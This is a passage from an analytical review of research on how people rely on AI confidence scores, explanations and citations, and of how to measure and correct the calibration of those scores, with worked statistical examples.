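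Clinical experience may protect people from incorrect AI advice better than ability alone. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which medical students deferred to incorrect AI advice more than experienced doctors did. Xu, one of the researchers, explains that an expert can check an explanation against existing knowledge, whereas a novice may treat the explanation as part of the evidence. All these studies used older models than people use now. Newer models make fewer mistakes on such questions, but their explanations for the remaining mistakes may be more convincing.

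### Outcomes that contradict the AI

Experienced doctors can still have trouble when contrary evidence arrives one case at a time. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) asked practising physicians to treat a series of fictitious patients. An AI classified each patient as highly or slightly sensitive to a medicine. All the patients were in fact equally sensitive, and the physicians could have learned this from the feedback they received.

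The medicine worked moderately well for both groups of patients in the first experiment and didn't work at all in the second. The physicians generally trusted the classification in both experiments and struggled to learn from the results. Vinas and colleagues report that physicians in the second experiment also failed to realise that the medicine was useless.

This is closer to neglecting the number of cases than anything in the experiments with documents and explanations, because each patient added a little evidence. But the physicians had to keep track of the results themselves. To see that the classification was wrong, they had to compare how often patients in the two groups improved, and to see that the medicine was useless, they had to know how often patients improve without it. A person could fail at this by misremembering the results or making the wrong comparison, even if a printed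 table would have made the answer obvious.

The AI gave a label instead of a confidence score. The findings suggest that a label alone can shape how people interpret what they see, but they can't show that a percentage causes people to disregard outcomes.

### Which kind of neglect the evidence supports

It remains unclear whether people neglect the number of cases behind a score. The main evidence that they do is still the null result for support in the experiment with film rules, and none of the experiments with documents or explanations displayed a case count. Wu and colleagues came closest to testing this. Their detailed responses contained more facts and citations and had a larger effect on people, which counts against the idea that people completely disregard the amount of evidence. But including two statistics in a paragraph is different from reporting 1,000 cases instead of ten, and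 the extra facts may have been persuasive because of their content rather than their number.

When source documents were one click away, most people opened them, and their decisions depended more on whether the AI's verdict was true than on how certain the AI was. People therefore don't ignore source documents as a general rule, though it is plausible that they check less when they are given a ready-made explanation or when the source is harder to reach.

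The best-supported claim is that people read the explanations they receive but have difficulty telling a sound one from a merely fluent one. Palta and colleagues, Irons and colleagues, and Khanna and colleagues all found this, with three different tasks. This difficulty also occurred in two experiments without any confidence score, so the score can't be its only cause.

Only Khanna and colleagues' comparison of formats directly addresses whether a score makes any of these problems worse. A stronger test would show participants the same AI output with a high score, a low score or no score, and randomly pair it with a document that supports or contradicts it. If the document changed participants' odds that the output was correct less when the score was high, even though the AI had not already taken the document into account, the score would be causing them to neglect the document.

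## What users look at and open

Most participants in the fact-checking experiment opened the source documents, but their task was to assess an AI's verdicts, and the documents were one click away. A person who asks a search engine how long to boil an egg has less reason to check. Records of eye movements and clicks can show how people treat evidence in both settings without relying on what they say afterwards. These records need careful interpretation, because people can look at a sentence without understanding it, and they leave links unopened for many reasons.

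### Eye movements during shift planning

Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, fitted 16 hospital staff with eye-tracking glasses while they used a prototype for planning nurses' shifts. Twelve were ward managers or assistant managers, who draw up shift plans, and four were nurses. A rule-based program suggested six changes to a shift plan, such as giving someone a day off, and participants accepted or declined each one. They did this once without reasons and once with a short reason under each suggestion, such as "reduction of overstaffing". The shift plan was the source evidence because it showed how many nurses were on each shift.

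| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Share of viewing time on the suggestions (median) | 18.8% | 23.7% |
| Share of viewing time on the shift plan (median) | 71.2% | 63.5% |
| Time on the suggestions (average) | 28 seconds | 42 seconds |
| Time on the shift plan (average) | 124 seconds | 104 seconds |
| Suggestions accepted, out of six (average) | 4.44 | 4.50 |

The changes in the shares of viewing time were statistically significant, but the changes in seconds were not reliable. Acceptance hardly changed.

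Rollwagen and colleagues think that the explanations took the place of checking the plan and mainly reassured people. That is possible, but a simpler explanation is that participants had more text to read. The area of the screen that counted as "suggestions" included the explanations, and a larger share of time there leaves a smaller share for everything else. Participants still spent about two thirds of their viewing time on the plan. The researchers counted how many suggestions people accepted, not whether accepting them was right, so the study can't show that looking less at the plan led to worse decisions.

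With 16 participants, the study could detect a large shift in gaze but not a modest change in acceptance. The variation in acceptance counts suggests a margin of error of roughly half a suggestion to one suggestion, so explanations could have raised or lowered acceptance by several percentage points without being detected. Three participants never noticed the explanations, which would have weakened any effect, and all 16 worked at the same hospital.

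The suggestions had no confidence score, so the eye-tracking results can't show whether a score draws attention away from evidence. In a separate part of the session, participants saw forecasts of staffing needs with a shaded band that was wider on days when the forecast was less certain. When asked which days were the most or least uncertain, they often chose the days where the band peaked or dipped, rather than where it was widest or narrowest. Their answers were scored from 0 to 1, based on how many of the days they chose were right and how many of the right days they found. They averaged between 0.28 and 0.50 on these questions, but at least 0.94 when asked which days needed action. A note explaining the band did not prevent the mistake. Eye tracking alone would not reveal it, because these participants had looked at the uncertainty but misread it.

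### Using the score to decide how to read

Interviews can show why people looked where they did. Qu, Arguello and Wang (2023), in *Understanding the Cognitive Influences of Interpretability Features*, asked 30 people to judge whether medical articles belonged to a topic that a classifier had assigned, such as surgery or mortality. Half of the assigned topics were wrong. Each person judged twelve articles from the title and abstract alone, and twelve that also came with a confidence score from 0 to 100% and highlighting they could switch on to see the sentences that had most influenced the classifier.

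In interviews, 21 participants said they had used the score to form a first guess before reading. Eight said the score or the highlighting had affected how they read, and some described skimming articles with high scores and reading those with low scores closely. This is consistent with people checking less when checking seems unnecessary. Eighteen others said they had compared the score with a decision they had already made.

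Two participants ignored the highlighting when the confidence score was low, because they thought an unsure system could not pick out useful sentences. Qu and colleagues consider this a mistake, since the highlighted sentences may still be the most relevant part of the article. But the highlighting was only an explanation. The source evidence was the abstract itself, which these participants may have read more carefully because they ignored the highlighting.

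Participants spent an average of 120 seconds per article with the score and highlighting and 105 seconds without them, so the times don't show that people skimmed in general. They could still have read quickly when scores were high and slowly when scores were low. Some also spent time working out whether to trust the new features. Participants' accuracy was 63% with the features and 60% without them, which was not a reliable difference, but their confidence in their own judgments rose from 3.7 to 5.2 on a seven-point scale.

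The interviews are some of the most direct evidence that a score can reduce reading, but they have limits. Participants described their habits from memory, and the score and the highlighting always appeared together, so the comparison of times and accuracy can't separate their effects. Participants also had or were working towards a postgraduate education, and they knew their task was to catch the classifier's mistakes.

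*Supporting High-Uncertainty Decisions through AI and Logic-Style Explanations* (Cau, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2023) reports a stock-trading study of 184 participants with little or no trading experience. They saw a price chart with technical indicators, an AI's prediction with a confidence percentage, and usually an explanation. After deciding whether to buy or sell, they ranked these three items by how much each had helped. The analysis of the rankings covered 139 people.

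| AI's confidence | Most helpful | Least helpful |
|---|---|---|
| High (75% to 90%) | Chart and AI prediction, with no reliable difference | Explanation |
| Low (12% to 55%) | Chart, followed by AI prediction | Explanation |

People seem to have relied less on the data, relative to the AI's prediction, when the AI was confident. Even then, the chart ranked at least as high as the prediction, so they had not abandoned the evidence. However, Cau and colleagues analysed high and low confidence separately, so their results don't establish that the rankings changed with confidence. Participants also ranked the prediction and its percentage as one item, so we can't tell how much the percentage itself mattered.

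Giving more weight to confident predictions could not help participants in this experiment, because Cau and colleagues chose cases so that the AI was right half the time at both confidence levels. Participants had no way of knowing this, and the strategy would normally be sensible. The rankings are also self-reports, and someone may look at a chart for a long time, follow the AI, and still remember the chart as more helpful.

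### Whether stated doubt makes people open sources

In a 2025 pilot by Sohn, Hong and Park, *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, six people judged an AI's answers to obscure quiz questions. Half of the answers began with "I'm not sure". Each answer came with a citation that either supported it or led to an unrelated page. Participants could click a "View Source" button before deciding whether to adopt the answer, and the pilot recorded their clicks.

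| | "I'm not sure" | No hedge |
|---|---|---|
| Sources opened | 70% | 30% |
| Answers adopted, matching citation | 56.7% | 63.3% |
| Answers adopted, unrelated citation | 50.0% | 60.0% |

The increase in checking is large. If the reported standard deviations of about 5 percentage points describe differences between participants, all six must have opened more sources after a hedge. By chance, six people would all change in the same direction only about one time in 32. The result fits the idea that doubt makes checking seem more worthwhile, but six people roughly in their twenties are too few and too similar to show how large the effect would be among users in general. The pilot also compared hedged answers only with answers that had no statement of confidence, so it can't show whether people would check less with a high score than with no score.

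The other results are much weaker. Sohn and colleagues conclude that hedging reduced adoption more when the citation was unrelated, but this is based on a difference of two answers. Out of 60 answers in each combination, people adopted four fewer with hedging when the citation matched and six fewer when it didn't.

When participants opened an answer's source, they adopted the answer 57.8% of the time if the citation matched and 16.1% of the time if it was unrelated. This suggests that opening a source made a difference, but the figures are hard to reconcile with the overall adoption rates. Participants adopted 66 of the 120 answers with unrelated citations. They had opened the source for 64 of those 120 and adopted about 10 of them, so they must have adopted nearly all of the other 56. The same calculation for matching citations gives an adoption rate of only about 62% when the source wasn't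 opened. The two rates should be similar, because people who haven't opened a source shouldn't be able to tell whether it matches. A link that revealed the mismatch wouldn't explain the gap, since it would have led people to adopt fewer of the answers with unrelated citations.

Participants who rejected answers with unrelated citations were being cautious, but this would not have made them more accurate in this experiment, because Sohn and colleagues balanced the answers so that half were right whatever the citation.

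### Clicks in Google's AI summaries

Outside the laboratory, people rarely open the sources behind an AI's answer. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) analysed the March 2025 browsing records of 900 US adults who had agreed to install a tracking app. Of their 68,879 Google searches, 12,593 (18%) produced an AI summary above the ordinary results, and most summaries cited at least three sources.

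| What people did next | Page with an AI summary | Page without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked an ordinary search result | 8% | 15% |
| Clicked a source cited in the summary | 1% | not applicable |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

The summaries had no numeric confidence score, so the 1% figure shows how rarely people opened the sources but can't show whether a score discouraged them from doing so. A summary without hedges may seem confident, but the records contain no comparison with hedged ones.

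Nor do the figures show that the summaries caused the fall in clicks on ordinary results. Google produced summaries for 60% of searches that began with a question word such as "who" or "why", but for only 8% of searches of one or two words. The two kinds of page therefore answered different searches. Suppose people click a result after 5% of simple questions and 16% of other searches, whether or not a summary appears. If simple questions make up 70% of searches with a summary and 10% of those without, the click rates will be:

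- with a summary: 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 16% = 8.3%
- without a summary: 0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 16% = 14.9%

These invented numbers reproduce the observed gap even though the summary has no effect in this example. The real summaries probably did replace some clicks, since they often answer the question on the page, but the size of that effect is unknown.

The measurement was also indirect. Pew Research Center repeated the searches in April to see which ones produced a summary, and by then some summaries may have changed, appeared or disappeared. It could match clicks only to the first three sources in each summary, which may make the 1% too low. But it counted clicks on links that appeared in both the summary and the ordinary results as clicks on the summary, which may make the figure too high. Neither problem is likely to change the finding that users rarely clicked on the sources.

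Leaving a source unopened can be reasonable, since the earlier calculation about checking implies that a two-minute check isn't worthwhile when a mistake would do little harm. Even without an AI summary, people clicked an ordinary result on only 15% of visits. The records don't show whether someone was looking up a film's release date or the safe dose of a medicine. A click rate for searches where a mistake could do serious harm would be much more informative than the overall rate.

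### Preferring answers with more citations

People seldom open citations, but they seem to like having them. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) built a website for *Search Arena* where people asked two anonymous AI models with web search their own questions and voted for the answer they preferred. The site collected about 24,000 conversations and 12,000 votes between March and May 2025.

To see which features went with winning, Miroyan and colleagues used a Bradley-Terry model, a standard method for analysing pairwise contests. In its usual form, with the features added,

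log odds that A beats B = (*s*<sub>A</sub> − *s*<sub>B</sub>) + β₁*x*₁ + β₂*x*₂ + …

Here *s* is the general strength of each AI model, each *x* is the normalised difference between the two answers on one feature, such as the number of citations, and β is the influence of that feature. The coefficient for the number of citations was 0.209, so if two answers were otherwise evenly matched, a one-unit advantage on the normalised scale would raise an answer's chance of winning from 50% to about 55%.

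Miroyan and colleagues then had a language model read the pages cited in about 800 conversations and judge whether each page supported the claim attached to it. The coefficient was 0.29 for citations that supported their claims and 0.27 for irrelevant ones, both of which correspond to about a 57% chance of winning. Citations that contradicted their claims had no significant effect.

This result would be expected if hardly anyone opens citations, because a supporting link and an irrelevant one look much the same until opened. Checking would also have taken a lot of work. Answers contained about six citations on average, so a careful voter would have had to open about a dozen pages before comparing two answers. But the votes don't show whether anyone opened the sources, and some voters may have opened them and been satisfied with a loose connection. The "irrelevant" group included pages on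 related subjects and claims that differed only subtly from the source.

If the language model sometimes mislabeled supporting citations as irrelevant, or the reverse, the two groups would look more alike than they were, which could also explain part of the similarity. Answer length could explain part of the preference, since longer answers have room for more citations and people preferred longer answers (coefficient 0.334). Miroyan and colleagues describe their analysis as correlational and call for controlled experiments.

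People may vote for an answer without believing it. Someone planning a holiday, for example, may prefer the answer with more links because it gives them more to explore. Such search assistants also usually show no numeric score, so we can't tell from the votes whether a high score would make people care less about citations.

Voters paid some attention to the sources. Answers that cited technology sites, community blogs or social media won slightly more often, while those that cited Wikipedia won slightly less often. Miroyan and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia articles may be too broad for a specific question or too old for a question about current events. Voters could have made such judgments from the site's name, without opening the page.

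Case counts had no detectable influence in the film-rule experiment, perhaps because they are harder to interpret than a row of links. But the number of links is a poor measure of how strong the evidence is, because some links may not support the claim, and readers have to open them to find out.

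## What a calibrated confidence score requires

For people who don't open an answer's sources, the confidence score, if there is one, is the only sign that the answer may be wrong. In the experiment with city photographs, accurate scores improved people's decisions more than exaggerated or understated ones did. Displaying a probability from the model doesn't ensure that the score is accurate, so someone has to decide what the score refers to, compare it with outcomes, and repeat the comparison when conditions change.

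### Calibration and discrimination

Let *s* be the displayed score. A system is perfectly calibrated if, for every score that it displays,

P(correct | *s*) = *s*

This is a statement about groups of outputs, so it doesn't reveal whether any particular output is right. To measure calibration, researchers usually sort outputs into bins with similar scores and calculate the expected calibration error (ECE):

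ECE = Σ (*n*<sub>b</sub> / *N*) × |accuracy<sub>b</sub> − confidence<sub>b</sub>|

Here *n*<sub>b</sub> is the number of outputs in bin *b*, *N* is the total number, and the last term is the gap between the bin's share of correct outputs and its average score.

Suppose an assistant marks 100 answers 90% and gets 70 of them right, and marks another 100 answers 60% and gets 60 right. Then

ECE = 0.5 × |0.70 − 0.90| + 0.5 × |0.60 − 0.60| = 0.10

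A low ECE is not enough to make a score useful. The assistant got 130 of the 200 answers right. If it had marked every answer 65%, its ECE would have been zero, but users couldn't have used the scores to decide which answers to check. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) and *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) give similar examples.

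Researchers therefore also measure discrimination, usually with the AUROC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means the scores don't separate right answers from wrong ones, and 1 means they separate them perfectly. A third measure, the Brier score, reflects both calibration and discrimination. It is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better.

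| Scores on 200 answers, 130 of them right | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (70 of 100 right) and 60% (60 of 100 right) | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.245 |
| The same two groups, marked 70% and 60% | 0 | 0.55 | 0.225 |
| 65% for every answer | 0 | 0.50 | 0.228 |
| 95% (95 of 100 right) and 35% (35 of 100 right) | 0 | 0.83 | 0.138 |

Changing the 90% label to 70% fixes the calibration but leaves the AUROC unchanged, because the answers stay in the same order. To match the last row, the assistant would need better information about which of its answers are wrong.

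*Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) compares several ways of scoring answers from the language model Gemini 3.5 Flash. One method had an ECE of only 0.008 but an AUROC of 0.69. The model's own stated confidence was less well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.076, but its AUROC was 0.81, so it would be the better guide to which answers to check first.

The ECE can also miss errors that cancel out within a bin. Suppose the bin from 80% to 90% contains 50 answers marked 81%, of which 45 are right, and 50 marked 89%, of which 40 are right. The average score and the accuracy are both 85%, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE, even though the answers with the lower score were right more often.

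### What the score refers to

A score needs to refer to an event that someone can check. For a film rule, the event might be that the next film meeting the conditions will have a good rating. The 31% certainty shown beside the windmill verdict in the fact-checking experiment measured entropy and didn't refer to an event of this kind.

Measuring whether a confidence score is calibrated depends on grading the answers correctly. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, gave 100 trivia questions to DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 and first graded the answers automatically against an answer key. The key listed ten Grand Slam titles for the tennis player Jimmy Connors, so the correct answer, eight, was graded as wrong. After the researchers checked the apparent errors by hand and dropped one disputed question, DeepSeek's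 accuracy rose from 86% to 91% and Claude's from 88% to 92%. The faulty grades had made justified confidence look like overconfidence. However, the researchers checked only answers graded as wrong, so they would have missed any wrong answers graded as correct.

The event can also be narrower than users assume. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) used AI models to check other models' responses for one type of error at a time. In the test for factual contradictions, a response without one counted as clean even if it contained another type of error. A judge's 95% confidence that a response has no factual contradiction therefore does not necessarily mean 95% confidence that the response is free of errors.

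When an answer makes several claims, the display has to make clear whether its confidence score covers one claim or all of them. If a paragraph makes five claims, each has a 90% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the chance that the whole paragraph is right is 0.9⁵, or 59%.

### Data from the population of use

To check calibration, researchers need cases that the system did not learn from and that resemble those its users will bring. A film rule's confidence usually does not meet the first condition, because the program finds the rule and calculates the confidence from the same table.

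*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) illustrates the second condition. On a quiz about charts, GPT-5.6 Sol's average stated confidence was 97.9%, and it answered 97.1% of the questions correctly. When it had to search a folder of financial documents containing many irrelevant ones, it answered only 78.9% correctly. A designer who displayed 98% beside its answers about documents, based on the chart quiz, would overstate its reliability by about 19 percentage points. The exact gap is uncertain because Sánchez found that several of his conclusions depended on the automatic grading.

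A model may not lower its stated confidence enough when questions get harder. Wang and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on two sets of mathematics problems after training that rewarded calibrated confidence. Its success rate was 39% lower on the harder set, but its average confidence was only 10% lower.

Designers can adjust the scores if they have enough graded cases from the right population. A common method, temperature scaling, divides a model's log odds by a constant chosen to fit the outcomes. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) applies it to 554 choices by GPT-4.1, which was right 53% of the time although its token probabilities averaged 97%. The best-fitting constant was 16.5, which would turn a score of 97.3% into about 55% in a choice between two options.

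Scaling brought GPT-4.1's average confidence within half a percentage point of its accuracy and reduced its expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.442 to 0.157, which is still large. The AUROC was 0.64 before scaling and 0.62 afterwards, so the adjusted scores were no better at separating right choices from wrong ones.

### Calibration within subgroups

A confidence score can be accurate on average but badly wrong for some users. Suppose a system gives a score of 80% to 1,000 answers, 900 in English and 100 in Welsh. If 747 of the English answers and 53 of the Welsh ones are right, overall accuracy is 80%, which matches the score. But accuracy is 83% in English and only 53% in Welsh, so the score is much too high for Welsh speakers.

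Multicalibration means calibration within every group on a chosen list. To measure how far a system falls short of it, *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the gap in each group and score bin by the group's share of all cases, then takes the largest result. This weighting can hide serious errors in small groups. In the example, the Welsh answers would contribute 0.1 × 0.27 = 0.027 and the English ones 0.9 × 0.03 = 0.027, although the Welsh speakers' scores are off by nine times as much. Designers should therefore look at the unweighted gaps too.

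The groups can also be kinds of verdict, rather than groups of people. When Liu and colleagues asked models whether responses conflicted with their source material, GPT-6 Sol missed 5.9% of the 943 faulty responses and wrongly flagged 28.8% of the 1,732 sound ones. It was therefore right about 79% of the time overall, but only about 64% of the time when it reported a fault and about 96% of the time when it didn't. A score of 79% beside every verdict would be calibrated overall, but about 15 points too high when the model reported a fault and about 17 points too low when it didn't.

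Checking more groups means fewer cases in each. If a score of 80% is accurate for a group, the observed accuracy in a sample of 25 cases will typically differ from 80% by about 8 points. With 400 cases, the typical difference is 2 points. A designer who checks dozens of groups will therefore find some large gaps between score and observed accuracy by chance.

Dai and colleagues showed this with simulated cases whose true probabilities they knew. They tested those probabilities against samples of outcomes, using around 50 groups and ten score bins. The measured error was above zero at every sample size, although the real error was zero. Before changing a score because of a gap in one group, designers should work out how large a gap to expect from chance.

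### Correcting for small samples

The simplest correction for a small sample is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, as the analyst who knew almost nothing about films did with rules A and B. Statisticians call the resulting success rate the Laplace estimate. It is the right probability that the next case will be a success if every true success rate from 0 to 100% was equally likely before any cases were seen. If most rules have success rates near 50%, the estimate is still too high for a rule like B, which covers only 11 films.

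Another approach is to calculate a range of plausible success rates and use its lower end. Wilson's formula for the lower end of a 95% interval is

lower bound = [*p* + *z*² / 2*n* − *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n* + *z*² / 4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*² / *n*)

where *p* is the raw success rate, *n* is the number of cases and *z* is 1.96. The bound is 72% for rule A and 62% for rule B.

| | Rule A (100 of 125) | Rule B (10 of 11) |
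|---|---|---|
| Raw confidence | 80% | 91% |
| Laplace estimate | 80% | 85% |
| Lower 95% Wilson bound | 72% | 62% |
| Upper 95% Wilson bound | 86% | 98% |

The lower bound reverses the order of the rules because rule B's range is much wider. It is useful for a cautious ranking, which puts a rule near the top only if many cases support it, but it is not a calibrated probability. If the assumption behind the Laplace estimate holds, rules that were right 10 times out of 11 will be right on about 85% of new cases. Displaying 62% would then understate rule B's accuracy by more than 20 points, and a user might reject it in favour of an alternative that is right 70% of the time.

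The most direct way to find the right correction is to check how past rules performed. A designer could collect all the rules that were right on about 10 of their first 11 cases and measure how often they were right on later cases. If they were right 75% of the time, then 75% is a reasonable score for the next rule with that record.

### Correcting for selection

Small-sample corrections assume that the rule was not chosen for its good record. Rule-learning programs choose rules on that basis, so their output includes some of the lucky rules that Kliegr and colleagues warn about.

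Suppose a program tries 1,000 meaningless rules that cover ten cases each, and the predicted outcome occurs in half of all cases. The chance that one of these rules is right at least nine times out of ten is

(10 + 1) / 2¹⁰ = 11 / 1,024 = 1.07%

because there are ten ways to get nine right and one way to get all ten. About 11 of the 1,000 rules will therefore show a confidence of 90% or more.

Suppose the program also tries 50 useful rules that are right 80% of the time. About 19 of them will reach 90% or more on ten cases. An analyst who looks only at rules with at least 90% confidence will see about 30 rules, of which 11 are worthless. On new cases, the 30 rules will be right about 69% of the time on average, but the Laplace estimate still gives each of them at least 83%.

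One solution is to test the selected rules on new cases. With 100 new cases each, the worthless rules would mostly score between 40% and 60% and the useful ones between 72% and 88%, so the analyst could easily tell them apart. But if the analyst displays only the rule with the best score on the new cases, that score will again be somewhat too high, and the analyst will need another set of cases to correct it.

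If there are no new cases, the analyst can set a stricter standard. The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable risk of a false alarm by the number of attempts. For a 5% risk across 1,000 rules, a rule needs a result that would happen by chance less than once in 20,000 tries. Being right in ten out of ten cases isn't enough, because that happens by chance about once in 1,000 tries. Even a rule with a perfect record would need at least 15 cases. If the program had tried 1,000 rules in the film example and half of all films had good ratings, rule A would easily pass and rule B would fail. But passing shows only that a rule probably does better than chance, so the analyst still has to estimate how often it is right.

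The same problem arises when researchers choose between prompts, thresholds or models. Liu and colleagues tried 36 settings for passing uncertain cases from one model to another, and reported the best one for each type of error. They point out that these results are optimistic because they chose and tested the settings on the same cases. They therefore also chose the settings on four fifths of the cases and tested them on the remaining fifth, rotating until every case had been tested.

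### When the data or the model changes

A calibrated score can become wrong even if the model stays the same. Suppose a diagnostic program is calibrated at a clinic where half the patients have a disease, and it gives one patient an 80% probability of having it, or odds of 4 to 1. At a clinic where only one patient in ten has the disease, the same symptoms would give odds of 4 × 1/9, or a probability of 31%.

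Model updates can also affect calibration, and newer models are not always better. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested the stated confidence of 15 language models on 200 multiple-choice questions. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst Brier score, 0.367, and did worse than Google's older Gemini 2.5 models. Scores also varied with a model's settings. GPT-5 scored 0.141 with low reasoning effort and 0.117 with the standard setting, so a company that switched to the low setting to save money would have to check its confidence scores again.

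Designers may have to do these checks themselves. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public technical reports for nine model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results. They describe the review as an illustration and may have missed isolated cases.

A regular calibration check needs enough cases to detect a change. If answers marked 90% are still right 90% of the time, the accuracy measured in a sample of 100 will typically be off by 3 points, so a drop to 80% would usually stand out. In a sample of 20, the typical error is almost 7 points, and the same drop could easily be mistaken for chance.

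### Three kinds of language-model confidence

A designer who wants a score from a language model has to choose between several methods that can disagree.

*Stated confidence*, the number or phrase that a model writes, is available for any model that people can prompt.

With *token probabilities*, an answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so an answer with two tokens at 0.9 and 0.8 has a probability of 0.72. Longer answers automatically get lower values, which researchers often correct by averaging over the tokens. The probability also applies only to a particular wording. If a model would write "Paris" 60% of the time and "the city of Paris" 35% of the time, neither figure is the 95% it gives to Paris as the answer.

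*Agreement across samples* is the share of repeated attempts in which the model gives the same answer. If eight out of ten answers are "Paris", the score is 80%. This method works without access to token probabilities, but it takes more computation because the model has to answer repeatedly.

Meyer and colleagues compared two forms of stated confidence with agreement among a model's repeated answers. The models either gave a number with the answer or answered a separate question afterwards about how likely the answer was to be true. To measure agreement, the researchers compared the original answer with three further attempts.

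| | DeepSeek Flash: ECE | DeepSeek Flash: AUROC | Claude Sonnet 5: ECE | Claude Sonnet 5: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated with the answer | 0.029 | 0.956 | 0.048 | 0.937 |
| Stated afterwards | 0.133 | 0.920 | 0.075 | 0.959 |
| Agreement | 0.064 | 0.765 | 0.144 | 0.790 |

Confidence stated with the answer did well for both models. Agreement between the answer and three extra attempts separated right answers from wrong ones least well, partly because it allows only four possible scores. A model can also make the same mistake each time. All three extra attempts agreed with four of DeepSeek's nine wrong answers and two of Claude's eight. Agreement between samples from one model is therefore weak evidence, like agreement between articles copied from the same press release.

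With so few errors, the differences between the two forms of stated confidence are uncertain. The test also used short trivia questions, most of which the models answered correctly, so the results may not apply to long answers or difficult questions.

The wording of the request also affected the scores. Meyer and colleagues kept each answer fixed and asked again, once for the probability that it was right and once for the probability that it was wrong, which they subtracted from 100%. The scores differed from those given for the original request by 4 to 8 percentage points on average, and for 4% to 9% of the answers, the score crossed a threshold of 80%. If a program warned users about answers scoring below 80%, some warnings would depend only on how the designer had phrased the question. Designers need to settle on the wording before testing calibration and retest if they change it.

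### How reliable stated confidence is in 2026

Results vary widely between models and tasks. In the ConfidenceBench test, a model that guessed at random among the four options and always stated 25% confidence would have a Brier score of 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse. The best two, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question (0.105).

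The Brier score also depends on how many answers are right, so it does not measure calibration alone. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate model and Claude Opus 4.6 the best calibrated, and ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude from this that accuracy and calibration are different. But the two models' Brier scores are identical to three decimal places, so this comparison is weak evidence. The human volunteer is a better example. Someone who was right 70.5% of the time and always stated 70.5% confidence would score 0.208. The volunteer's score was lower, which is better, so the volunteer must have been good at telling right answers from wrong ones.

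The questions were also unusual, as a quarter of them asked about things hardly anyone could know, such as the colour of a kiosk on a Madrid street corner on a certain day. A model's score on this test may therefore be a poor guide to its calibration on ordinary questions.

*Confidence Comes from Experience* reports the ECE of stated confidence in three separate evaluations:

| | First evaluation | Second evaluation | Third evaluation |
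|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.076 | 0.222 | 0.159 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 0.087 | 0.256 | 0.316 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.025 | 0.059 | 0.075 |

Claude's stated confidence was much better calibrated than the other two models', but every model's calibration error was at least twice as high in each of the other evaluations as in the first. A single calibration figure for a model therefore cannot replace a test on the task in question.

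When confidence scores are wrong, they are usually too high. Wang and colleagues found that three small open models gave confidence scores below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses to mathematics problems, and that their scores were usually high even when their answers were wrong. According to Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, models tend to be reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after their initial training, but lose some of that calibration when developers train them to follow instructions and produce answers that human raters prefer. Most tests also give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, which rewards guessing.

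Developers can train models to state better numbers by adding a reward for calibration. A common formula is

reward = *z* − (*c* − *z*)²

where *z* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *c* is the stated confidence. For an answer with a 30% chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.63 if the model states 95% and 0.21 if it states 30%. The reward therefore favours honesty, but the model can learn this only if it sometimes tries low numbers. Wang and colleagues show that the push towards or away from any number is proportional to how often the model already states it. When they trained Qwen3-8B with this reward, the ECE fell but the AUROC didn't improve, because the model kept choosing among a few high values.

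The proposed remedy is to first train the model on a wider range of confidence scores. The target for each response is halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the response's outcome, which counts as 100% if right and 0% if wrong. If the model solves a problem in 60% of its attempts, right responses get a target of 80% and wrong ones 30%, so the average target across all attempts is still 60%. This first step improved both calibration and discrimination for five training methods across 16 sets of test questions.

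Some companies now offer *decision models*, which choose from a fixed list of verdicts and return a probability for each instead of writing text. Liu and colleagues found that these models' probabilities were also overconfident, though less so than those of the GPT-6 models in the comparison, and that they separated right verdicts from wrong ones only moderately well.

### Whether stated confidence follows the evidence

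When an AI answers from documents, its confidence should change with what the documents contain. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) tested this by giving language models stronger or weaker evidence for an answer. The models' stated confidence rose significantly with stronger evidence (*p* = 0.015), as did agreement across samples (*p* = 0.038). Token probabilities were less dependable, and GPT-4o's did not properly reflect how specific the evidence was or how credible its source.

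A confidence score can rise when it should, but by too much or too little. Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, measured how large the change should be. They gave models the same question with different sets of evidence and sampled ten answers for each set to see how often the model succeeded. They also measured the model's confidence before it answered, as the probability that it would choose to answer instead of asking for more information.

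Ordinary calibration doesn't guarantee that confidence follows the evidence. Suppose a model succeeds 10% of the time with half the documents and 90% of the time with all of them. If the two situations are equally common, a constant confidence of 50% is perfectly calibrated, although it is off by 40 percentage points in both. Li, Shung and Stadie therefore also require confidence to change by the same amount as the success rate when new evidence changes that rate.

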